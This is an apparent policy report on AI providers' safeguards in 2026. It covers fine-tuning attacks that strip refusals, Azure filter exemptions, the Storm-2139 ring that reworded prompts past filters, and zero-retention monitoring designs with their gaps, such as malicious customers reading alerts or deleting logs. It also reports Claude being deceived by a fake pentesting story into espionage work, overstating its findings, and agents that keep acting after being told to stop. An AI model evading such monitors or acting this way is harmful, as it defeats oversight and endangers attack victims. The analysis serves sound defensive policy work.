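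A developer can also inspect a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *CANARY* (2026), a June preprint, proposes comparing these states on the premise that a small share of bad training data, 1% to 5%, changes them before it affects any answer. The method needs no examples of harmful behaviour and no generated text, and it doesn't depend on asking the right question. It would suit a company hosting fine-tuning, which has the weights.

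### OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was winding down its fine-tuning service, where most of these attacks and checks had taken place. OpenAI wound it down in stages while retiring the older models that customers had fine-tuned.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run fine-tuning lose the chance to start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
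| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down, together with the models customers trained from them |

The October date comes from the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the final shutdown date comes from a notice of 14 October. Customers can keep using models they have already trained until the final shutdown. Someone who trained GPT-4.1 to stop refusing requests in 2025, and was never caught by OpenAI, could therefore have kept that model throughout the wind-down.

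The July rule sorts customers by recent use, which has little to do with trustworthiness. It would have excluded a hospital with a good reason to fine-tune for the first time, but not an attacker who kept querying a weakened model.

OpenAI gave a commercial and technical reason for the closure. In an e-mail to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), it described newer models such as GPT-5.5 as much better at following instructions and formats. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster," the company wrote, so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Sawers presents this explanation favorably and was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for some of the alternatives, but the quotation comes from OpenAI.

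Customers suggested other reasons for the closure. One in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether the company was saving money, and another in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* blamed a shortage of computing power. Neither customer mentions misuse, and OpenAI's notice doesn't either. The closure removes a way of attacking OpenAI's models, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI closed the service for this reason.

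GPT-4.1's short retirement notice doesn't show that OpenAI had safety or compliance concerns about the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless such concerns require a faster timeline, and it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. But it also gave about three months for some of its text-to-speech models, and it gives no reason in either case.

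From January 2027, the closure will also make it harder for outsiders to repeat safety studies that used OpenAI's service, or to test a new defence on a commercial GPT model. Egler and colleagues trained all thirteen of their models through the service, and Davies and colleagues ran their attack there.

### What remains in December 2026

At OpenAI, customers who met the July rule can still train models until 6 January, but only older ones. In May, a customer on the forum listed only the GPT-4.1 family as available for ordinary fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers. An August version of OpenAI's guide also included a 2024 version of GPT-4o, for training with images. With o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano gone in October, the newest model left dates from April 2025. Anyone who trains one in the first week of January will have it for little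 more than a week. The documented checks are the data screen and the 13-category test.

There may be exceptions for larger customers. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but doesn't specify whether this covers fine-tuned versions. Its 2024 announcement also covered a custom models programme, separate from the self-serve platform, and the closure timetable doesn't mention this programme. If it continues, OpenAI will offer fine-tuning only to customers it has chosen individually, which is close to what Halawi and colleagues recommended.

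The latest evidence on other companies is from May 2026, and their terms may have changed since. Microsoft was then still publishing instructions for fine-tuning on Azure. Its guide listed four open models as available only on one type of account, which implies that the rest of the list was other models, presumably OpenAI's. If Microsoft has kept its 2025 rules, it screens the data and tests the model before deployment. OpenAI's timetable covers its own platform, so a customer shut out there in May could in principle have taken the same dataset to Azure.

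Sawers reports, without naming versions, that Google still let enterprise customers fine-tune Gemini models on Vertex AI and that Amazon did the same for Claude on Bedrock. The best independent evidence on the companies' checks is a 2025 study by Murphy and colleagues, which found a screen on training data at Bedrock and none at Vertex AI. Google may have added a screen since then, and either company may test finished models or verify customers in ways that an attack through the training data would not reveal.

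## Microsoft's Azure OpenAI: customers who can switch off filters and monitoring

When companies use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, Microsoft does not pass their prompts or the models' answers to OpenAI. Microsoft is therefore responsible for filtering requests and watching for abuse, and it decides which customers can do without these safeguards.

### The default filters and monitoring

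Microsoft's filters are classifiers that check every prompt and answer in real time for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade what they find as safe, low, medium or high in severity. By default they block anything graded medium or high, according to *Content filtering with Azure AI Studio*, a copy of Microsoft's 2024 documentation on an Indonesian university's website. For OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, Microsoft also uses software by default to rewrite every prompt to reduce, among other things, depictions of public figures, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) in a lawsuit over stolen accounts.

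Customers can set separate filter thresholds for prompts and answers without special approval. They can also choose to receive an answer while the filter is still checking it, so a warning may arrive after the harmful text. Under the 2024 documentation, customers needed approval even to let medium-severity material through. As of June 2026, Microsoft required approval for turning the filters "partially or fully off", but it is unclear whether ordinary customers still needed approval to let medium-severity material through.

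Abuse monitoring software tracks how often and how severely a customer's requests trigger the classifiers. If the pattern looks suspicious, Microsoft can have AI models and, where necessary, employees review a sample of prompts and answers. The employees can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, and a manager has to approve their access. Microsoft told the court in 2025 that it stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days for abuse monitoring. When reviewers confirm abuse, Microsoft e-mails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Customers can lose access for severe or repeated abuse.

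### Who can switch them off

Microsoft approves some customers for modified filtering, which lets them turn the filters partly or fully off. It also approves some for modified abuse monitoring, under which it no longer stores their prompts and answers and its employees no longer review them, much as under zero data retention at Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers apply for each on a separate form.

Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. In May 2024, a company without an account team could not get one to qualify, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. An account team presumably knows that its client is a real business with real staff, so a front company would find this status hard to fake. But having an account team mostly reflects a commercial relationship,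 so a careless corporation can qualify when a careful start-up cannot.

Customers can apply to change the monitoring on broad grounds. In July 2025, Microsoft offered the change to customers with highly sensitive or confidential data, and to those who conclude that they "don't want or don't have the right" to let Microsoft store and review their text. In the complaint, Microsoft described the typical case more narrowly, as one where harmful output or misuse is also unlikely, and said applicants must attest to specific uses.

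Microsoft has been less specific about filtering. It told the court that the approved customers were "trusted", and the November 2024 rules in its *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* limited both exemptions to certain uses. A company that moderates posts for a social network, for example, might want the filters off because it has to send the model the kind of material they block.

Customers approved for modified filtering are also allowed to do more. According to the complaint, Microsoft's code of conduct bans the use of its AI services to identify people by their faces, except by customers with modified filtering. These customers must still follow the content rules, such as the ban on producing sexually explicit images, but the filter no longer enforces that ban.

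### One customer with both exemptions

A single customer can apply to modify both the filters and the monitoring. Microsoft's June 2026 rules invite customers who qualify to request "modified Guardrails and/or modified abuse monitoring" (guardrails is its newer name for the filters). The basic eligibility test is the same for each, but Microsoft says some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off the monitoring. The rules don't show whether Microsoft has ever granted both to one customer.

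A customer with both exemptions would still face the model's refusal training. Microsoft says it "may" also continue automated review, in which software, including AI models, checks prompts and answers as they pass without storing them. Because Microsoft doesn't commit to this review, customers and outsiders can't count on it. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can slow down or suspend the account. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of further limits.

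Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. The problem is probably worse when the customer has also switched off the filters. Suppose the moderation company sends the model thousands of violent or sexual messages a day. Automated review would find a lot of alarming text, nearly all of it legitimate. If an employee slipped in requests of his own, the software would have to detect them as they came in, because nobody at Microsoft could read them later.

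This customer would be even harder to supervise if it used a fine-tuned model. By default, Microsoft's filters cover models that customers have fine-tuned. With the filters off and human review gone, Microsoft would rely mainly on its test of the model before deployment and any automated review it still ran.

### Storm-2139: selling access to other people's accounts

In July 2024, Phillip Misner, head of Microsoft's AI incident response team, noticed that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. His team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, and the response expanded across the company, according to Microsoft's May 2025 account.

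Microsoft calls the group behind the thefts Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published in February 2025, divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often with different tiers of service and payment; and users, who made the images. Users didn't need an Azure account or much technical skill, because the software sent their requests to Microsoft under a real customer's key, and that customer paid for the usage. An anonymous e-mail to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of these services had more than 3,500 users, but the sender may have had a grudge, and no other source gives the figure.

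Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images of celebrities, women and people of colour, many of them sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful. Three of the users Microsoft sued did not appear to have used the stolen access to make anything that broke its rules, and presumably just wanted a paid service for free.

Microsoft's accounts of how the group got the keys differ a little. In January 2025, Masada wrote for the company in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group had used credentials scraped from public websites. In its complaint, filed the following month, Microsoft said it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys, but noted that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in data from breaches. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania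 and New Jersey.

Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, helped the affected customers improve their security and strengthened its filters against the tricks the group had used. Microsoft says replacing the keys ended the group's use of those accounts in September 2024, but it alleges that the wider scheme continued until at least January 2025. The identifying label Microsoft attaches to images made with its AI helped investigators trace many of the pictures.

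The company sued in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. When the case became public in January, members of the group began blaming one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft had identified two more people, in Florida and Illinois, but was not naming them.

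These are one side's allegations, and it is unclear how the case ended. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer people to the criminal authorities. In the July 2026 version of *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft claims to have cut off the group's revenue but mentions no arrests or judgment, though it reports arrests in a case against another group and prison sentences in a third case.

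### Whether the stolen accounts had weaker filters

The record does not show that any of the stolen accounts had modified filtering or monitoring. Microsoft describes both exemptions in the complaint, but only to explain how Azure works, and never connects them to the customers whose keys the group stole.

Most of the evidence suggests that the filters were working. They rejected requests for images of celebrities, and users reworded their prompts and shared ways of getting them through. The group's software also reported when Azure had rejected a prompt, which would have been of little use on an account with the filters off. Microsoft alleges that the group "purposely altered the capabilities" of the services, which could mean that someone had changed the accounts' settings. But the methods in the complaint are ways of getting around the filters and access controls, and none involves an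 approved exemption.

This doesn't prove that every account had the default settings. Microsoft does not give each account's settings, and even ordinary customers can adjust some thresholds. It is harder to tell whether the monitoring was on. Microsoft's investigators analysed the group's prompts, which might mean Microsoft had stored them, but the group's own server also logged prompts and saved images. The case is good evidence that people steal and resell access to AI services, but not that anyone has abused Azure's exemptions.

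### What a stolen key gives the thief

Azure treats anyone who presents a customer's API key as that customer. In the third route to harm, Microsoft could therefore investigate a company thoroughly, approve it for good reasons and still end up serving a stranger who holds its key.

Storm-2139's users still had to get past the filters. Someone who stole a key from a customer with modified filtering would presumably face only the filters that customer had left on, because the settings belong to the customer's Azure resource, not to the person sending the request. If the customer also had modified monitoring, Microsoft would have no stored prompts to examine after discovering the theft. The safety of an exempt account therefore depends heavily on how well the customer protects its keys. Having an account team does not show that a customer protects them well, though Microsoft may check this as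 one of the additional requirements mentioned in its rules.

The customer can also notice a theft, because the thief's requests appear on its bill. Storm-2139 ran down its victims' account balances. A small firm would probably notice quickly, but a large one that already spends heavily on AI could easily miss the theft for some time, and large firms are more likely to have exemptions.

For live systems, Microsoft advises customers to replace keys with its identity service, Entra ID, which can limit what each user or program may do. Customers who keep using keys should change them regularly and monitor who has them. These measures help, but other credentials can leak too. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attack on an Azure customer, outside AI services, that Microsoft analysed in September 2026. The attacker logged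 in with the credentials of two of the customer's applications and tried more than 100 times in about seven minutes to delete storage accounts. One application's credentials had appeared in a public GitHub post, though Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker had found them there.

Extra login checks for employees would not have stopped this, because the applications log in without a person. Protection on the stored data itself limited the damage by blocking some of the deletions, even though the attacker's credentials were valid. For an AI service, the closest equivalent is a filter that applies to every request, whoever sends it, and modified filtering lets a customer switch that filter off.

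## Zero data retention for Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models

Zero data retention (ZDR) leaves the developer without a record of what a customer did. Real-time classifiers stay on, and the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. In June 2026, Anthropic decided it needed the record for its most capable models and stopped offering ZDR on them. Less than three months later, after customer complaints and a competing offer from OpenAI, it announced a system that keeps the record with the customer.

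### Misuse that shows only across many requests

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what a developer can miss, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator might ask either question, but together they could mean that someone is preparing an attack.

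A filter that checks one exchange at a time can't take earlier questions into account. As an invented example, suppose one customer in 100,000 is an attacker, and a certain kind of question is one and a half times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest engineer. One such question raises the odds to 1.5 in 100,000, which is too low to justify blocking it. Thirty such questions, if each were independent evidence, would multiply the odds by 1.5³⁰, or roughly 190,000, so the customer would probably be an attacker. If the developer deletes each exchange immediately, the calculation starts again from one in 100,000 every time. The real gain from keeping exchanges is smaller, because real questions aren't independent and honest security engineers also ask long runs of them.

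Repeated attempts at a jailbreak are easier to spot. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation had a 1 in 200 chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 78% chance of at least one success. A developer can detect the attack from the long run of near-identical failures, but only if it retains them. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which its classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests.

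The same is true of stolen credentials. Anthropic says it has seen misuse involving credentials stolen from its enterprise customers. Help Net Security points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually and stand out only against the customer's usual traffic.

Detecting these patterns doesn't strictly require keeping the text. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says a system has to store something to detect behaviour over time, but that security teams have worked from derived indicators for a generation. A developer could keep a running score for each account and delete the prompts.

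But a score covers only the patterns that someone thought of in advance. A developer that learns of a new attack technique today can search last month's stored prompts for it, but last month's scores would probably be useless. Stored text also lets a reviewer check whether an alarm is real.

The 30-day retention period is somewhat arbitrary. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't show that this means 30 days. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report assumed an attacker who needs answers over weeks or months, and 30 days of data would cover only part of a project that takes months.

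### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic or its cloud partner keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days when customers use a Covered Model, Anthropic's label for models whose abilities bring extra data and access rules. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists both. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while Anthropic limits Mythos to approved partners.

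The rule did not affect consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It affected only organisations with ZDR, which could keep it for older models but had to turn on storage to use the new ones. For customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the stored text stayed with the cloud provider. Anthropic later said it would not require storage for the latest version of its Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

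By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers could also add their own encryption keys.

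In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

### The case for privacy

Customers had serious objections. A hospital's prompts contain information about patients who have no contract with Anthropic, and a bank's contain information about its clients. Besides having to renegotiate contracts, as described earlier, many of these firms must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, which their own staff are trained and cleared to handle. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges this and reports that customers still saw value in having a person check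 each flag, as long as that person was one of their own staff.

If a law firm's question about a client accused of fraud triggers a false alarm, an Anthropic reviewer might read privileged material about the client under the June rule, even though the client did nothing wrong by hiring a lawyer. The tamper-proof log would record the intrusion but not prevent it. Because misuse is rare, most alarms could easily come from honest customers.

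For European customers, storage by the provider is also awkward to approve under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and under sector rules on health and financial records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Stored text can leak, or a court can demand it, so a company that has promised its clients confidentiality has good reason to want as few copies as possible.

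A customer that can't accept a strict retention rule may move to a competitor that monitors less, and then the rule protects nobody. This safety argument against the rule is convenient for a company that wants to keep its customers, but Anthropic's worry about competitors suggests that customers might really have left.

### OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's compromise

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models. Its existing safety systems for ZDR customers judged each interaction separately. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them. Customers keep the text on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that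 only the customer holds.

OpenAI wrote, without naming Anthropic, that some recent deployments had required customers to let their AI provider keep sensitive content. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web. Early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after developing it with more than 100 customers. Eight members of a security group for large US banks helped define what a bank would need. Customers can store the text in their own Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of that text for attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but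 the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer.

Anthropic still maintains that detection needs stored data, but it no longer insists on holding that data itself. Metz writes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Bloomberg, November) that customers still have to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The Stack had reported in September that customers would keep them under their own retention policies, so Anthropic may have set the 30-day period later.

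EFS, the replacement for retention, was not ready in September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with the August risk report, in which Anthropic called retention essential weeks earlier. Anthropic no longer had stored text from those customers to search for the patterns that had prompted the retention rule.

The waiver covers Fable but not Mythos, and customers can use it only for their own internal business applications, which should exclude a public chat window like the insurer's. Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the waiver if a customer misuses it. But Anthropic also lets some companies that build products on Claude extend the option to their own eligible business customers. Anthropic agrees the terms with those companies, so the quality of the vetting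 may depend partly on them.

### Rollout by December 2026

Both systems had reached some customers by late November, but it is unclear how many.

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. By 26 November, OpenAI's product page presented it, combined with ZDR, as one of two parts of Private Intelligence, a package for businesses, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

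OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether the company published one, and neither of these November reports mentions it. The Next Web noted in August that, until the paper appeared, nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's central claim that the system traces patterns across interactions without any OpenAI staff reading those interactions.

Anthropic began releasing an early version of EFS on 23 November. Customers have to apply, and completing the form doesn't guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. On 24 November, the company was still offering the temporary ZDR option, which by then also covered Fable 5.2, released that month. Some customers were therefore probably still using Anthropic's strongest generally available model in December without Anthropic's logs or EFS.

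### How the two designs divide the work

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | Customer keys are an option | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic | Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider | OpenAI's automated systems |
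| What the customer learns from an alert | No set notice | Details of the transcript | The full alert |
| What the developer learns | Approved reviewers can read the flagged text | That there was an alert, without the text | Category and severity, without the text |
| Who decides what to do | Anthropic | The customer; Anthropic's role is unclear | The customer, and OpenAI on enforcement |

The EFS column describes a customer that uses every part of the system. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so another customer might store its own logs and still let Anthropic's staff review flagged text.

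Anthropic also receives a signal, though its September announcement suggested otherwise. The company wrote that flags go directly to customers, whose own staff take over. In November, Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert but could not access the related data. Turow did not specify what the alert contains. If it includes the customer's name and the type of misuse, Anthropic knows about as much as OpenAI does.

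The developers differ more clearly in what they do next. OpenAI says it can use the signal to decide whether to take enforcement action, while Anthropic says the customer decides how to respond. Anthropic's enforcement systems explicitly cover customers on temporary ZDR and presumably cover EFS customers too, but the company hasn't said whether an EFS alert alone could lead it to suspend an account.

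Gogia described the August dispute as a disagreement over evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case details and the vendor to keep only the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Gogia thinks OpenAI's design is feasible but hard to verify.

### When the malicious customer gets the alert

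Both designs work best if the customer wants to stop the misuse. If the customer is a front company for a criminal group, both designs send the group the most detailed account of its own detection.

The hypothetical security consultancy from the first section uses the model against a company that never hired it. After some weeks, the software detects an attack spread over several conversations. With EFS, the consultancy gets an alert with details of the transcript, so it learns which conversations led to the alert and can change its approach, whereas an ordinary attacker usually has to guess why a developer closed an account.

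Anthropic learns only that there was an alert, and OpenAI's staff would see perhaps a cyber category and a high severity rating. If either company asks for an explanation, the consultancy can reply that it was running an authorised test and owes its client confidentiality, which an honest consultancy might also say. Under the June rule, a reviewer could have opened the conversations and looked for signs that the story was false, such as instructions to sell the stolen data.

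Even without the text, OpenAI could suspend the account based on the signal and leave the customer to appeal, since customers can choose to share relevant content to clarify legitimate activity. This puts the burden of proof on the customer, which would be hard on the consultancy but also on a law firm that isn't allowed to share its content. How often legitimate customers would face this depends on the rate of false alarms, and OpenAI has given little detail on how it will handle them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*.

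OpenAI already makes one exception to ZDR. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as such for manual review. A similar exception for high-severity biological alerts, for example, would let a person check the rare cases where a mistake could be catastrophic, but neither company has announced one. Banks and hospitals would probably object to it less than to general storage, though a vaccine company might find it nearly as bad as the June rule.

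A malicious customer could also try to delete or alter logs before the software scans them, or withdraw the key, because it controls the storage, the access policies and the keys. According to Turow, the software will do "occasional" 15-minute scans, which may leave gaps between them. The developer could block requests whenever a scan fails, and could compare the stored logs with its own count of requests. Anthropic and OpenAI may do both, but neither has described such measures.

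An attacker could also spread the work over several front companies. Both developers want to detect misuse that spans accounts, which is feasible when one customer holds all the accounts and their logs. When each company's text is stored separately under its own keys, the software would have to compare signals derived from the text instead, and neither developer has said whether it can. The June rule had a milder version of this problem because text from Bedrock and Google Cloud customers stayed with those providers.

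This makes vetting more important. A large bank is very unlikely to be a criminal front, and large companies did much to shape EFS. But the risk will grow if Anthropic makes EFS broadly available, as it intends, particularly because on Amazon Bedrock it allows only EFS customers into the programme that reduces its cyber blocking.

### Insiders, stolen keys and accidents

Customer-held alerts are much better suited to catching insiders. The technician who uses a vaccine company's access in the evenings might leave no lasting record under plain ZDR unless his employer kept one. With either new system, the employer has the text and gets the alert. It knows who was logged in and whether the project was authorised, while Anthropic's reviewers would have had to ask. The employer can also discipline him, whereas a developer can only cut off access.

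This works if someone at the company reads the alerts and isn't the one misusing the model. Help Net Security points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue. A bank with a security team can do so around the clock, but a ten-person biotech firm may leave its alerts unread for weeks. The administrator who receives the alerts could also be the one abusing the system. The developer's own signal is a useful backup in these cases if someone at Anthropic or OpenAI follows up when a customer doesn't respond.

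A customer whose key is stolen is a victim and wants to cooperate. Monitoring that compares requests over time might detect the theft before it shows up on the bill, and the customer can replace the key as soon as it sees the alert. Storm-2139 used keys from several of Microsoft's customers. Anthropic looks for signs of leaked credentials to catch this kind of case.

A thief who also gets into the customer's cloud account is more dangerous, because the logs and perhaps the alerts are now kept there and the thief could delete them. Customers who keep their own logs would do well to use the kind of protection against deletion that limited the damage in the attack on an Azure customer, and to send the alerts somewhere else. Under the June rule, a thief in a direct customer's systems could not have reached Anthropic's copy.

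Monitoring of either kind can do little to prevent an honest customer from accidentally weakening its model, but it could reveal the results. If a company's product gives harmful answers to its users, the pattern may show up in the stored conversations. An alert is then useful to the customer, which didn't know about the problem and wants to fix it. Monitoring could also reveal AI agents that go wrong without anyone intending it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop, and Anthropic says it has seen agents act destructively on their own.

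### Hiding requests while the model processes them

ZDR and the new monitoring systems cover text after the model has answered, but the developer's servers still handle it during processing. On 25 November, OpenAI began testing Private Inference, the second part of its Private Intelligence package, with a small group of customers. It uses confidential computing, in which the processor isolates data in protected hardware while working on it, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Before sending anything, the customer can verify the protected environment through a check called attestation.

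This would remove most of the customer's remaining need to trust OpenAI's promises about access. It would also require the real-time classifiers to work inside the protected environment or on whatever limited signals leave it. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can support strong safeguards without routine human access. In his conference talk, he lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

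Updates illustrate the difficulty. When someone finds a new jailbreak, OpenAI needs to change its classifiers quickly, perhaps the same day. But the customer relies on attestation to ensure that nobody changes the software without its knowledge, because an update that improves the classifier could look much like one that copies out the customer's prompts.

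## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) relaxes the real-time filters for security professionals after the company has checked who they are and what they do, whereas zero data retention leaves those filters on. This trusted-access programme covers only hacking, so the usual blocks still apply when members ask about biology.

### Why a user's word is not enough

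Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 with classifiers that scan each request for prohibited or high-risk hacking content before the model can respond. The classifiers soon blocked people who had ordinary reasons for their requests. A writer at the software security site AppSec Santa (2026) got a policy-violation notice from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a request about a worm that targets Claude Code. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting a similar notice after he asked about new configuration options for Git, a program that tracks changes to code.

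The blocks are a bigger problem for people whose job is to attack systems. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, and may need working attack code. If Anthropic let such users simply state that they have permission, most would probably be telling the truth, but attackers could make the same claim, as some did in 2025.

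Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to breaking in.

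Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had to check Claude's results carefully, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity triggered its detection systems, and spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the operators had an exemption, and the CVP did not exist yet. They got past refusal training with a story that a real penetration tester would also tell, and they mostly used standard open-source testing tools. The CVP moves some of the checking of such stories outside the conversation, to documents and registries.

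### From Project Glasswing to one programme

In early April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with about 50 partners, among them JPMorganChase, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave them Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to find and fix flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a usable attack. Also in April, outsiders gained unauthorised access to the model through a contractor.

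The CVP began separately, as a form for people blocked by the new filters on Opus 4.7. Successful applicants all received the same level of access, with fewer blocks on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. The form, called *Cyber Use Case*, at first excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic later warned applicants that it expected to reject some eligible people by mistake.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Glasswing, according to CyberScoop. On 12 June, it disabled its most advanced models for all customers to comply with a US export-control directive, MeriTalk reported. On 27 June, the government allowed it to restore Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

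In August, Anthropic tried a way of sharing Mythos 5 that depends less on vetting. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because it lets a malicious user steer the model. Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes but doesn't let them ask the model to write an attack. This suits companies that want their software repaired, but not penetration testers, who need to give the model instructions.

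Anthropic merged Glasswing and the CVP on 6 October 2026 and divided the new programme into three tiers. It moved Glasswing members to the highest tier without requiring new approval for the models they already used. Some of them therefore probably hold that tier because they joined early, whereas new applicants have to explain why a lower tier isn't enough.

### What each tier allows

The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's guide for applicants, as it stood in early December.

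| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing attack tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only: testing firms and in-house or government red teams | Organisations only: teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
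| Evidence | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | Business verification plus proof of a testing record, accreditation or security programme | Business verification plus proof of authority to test such systems and a list of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
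| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand was causing delays | None |

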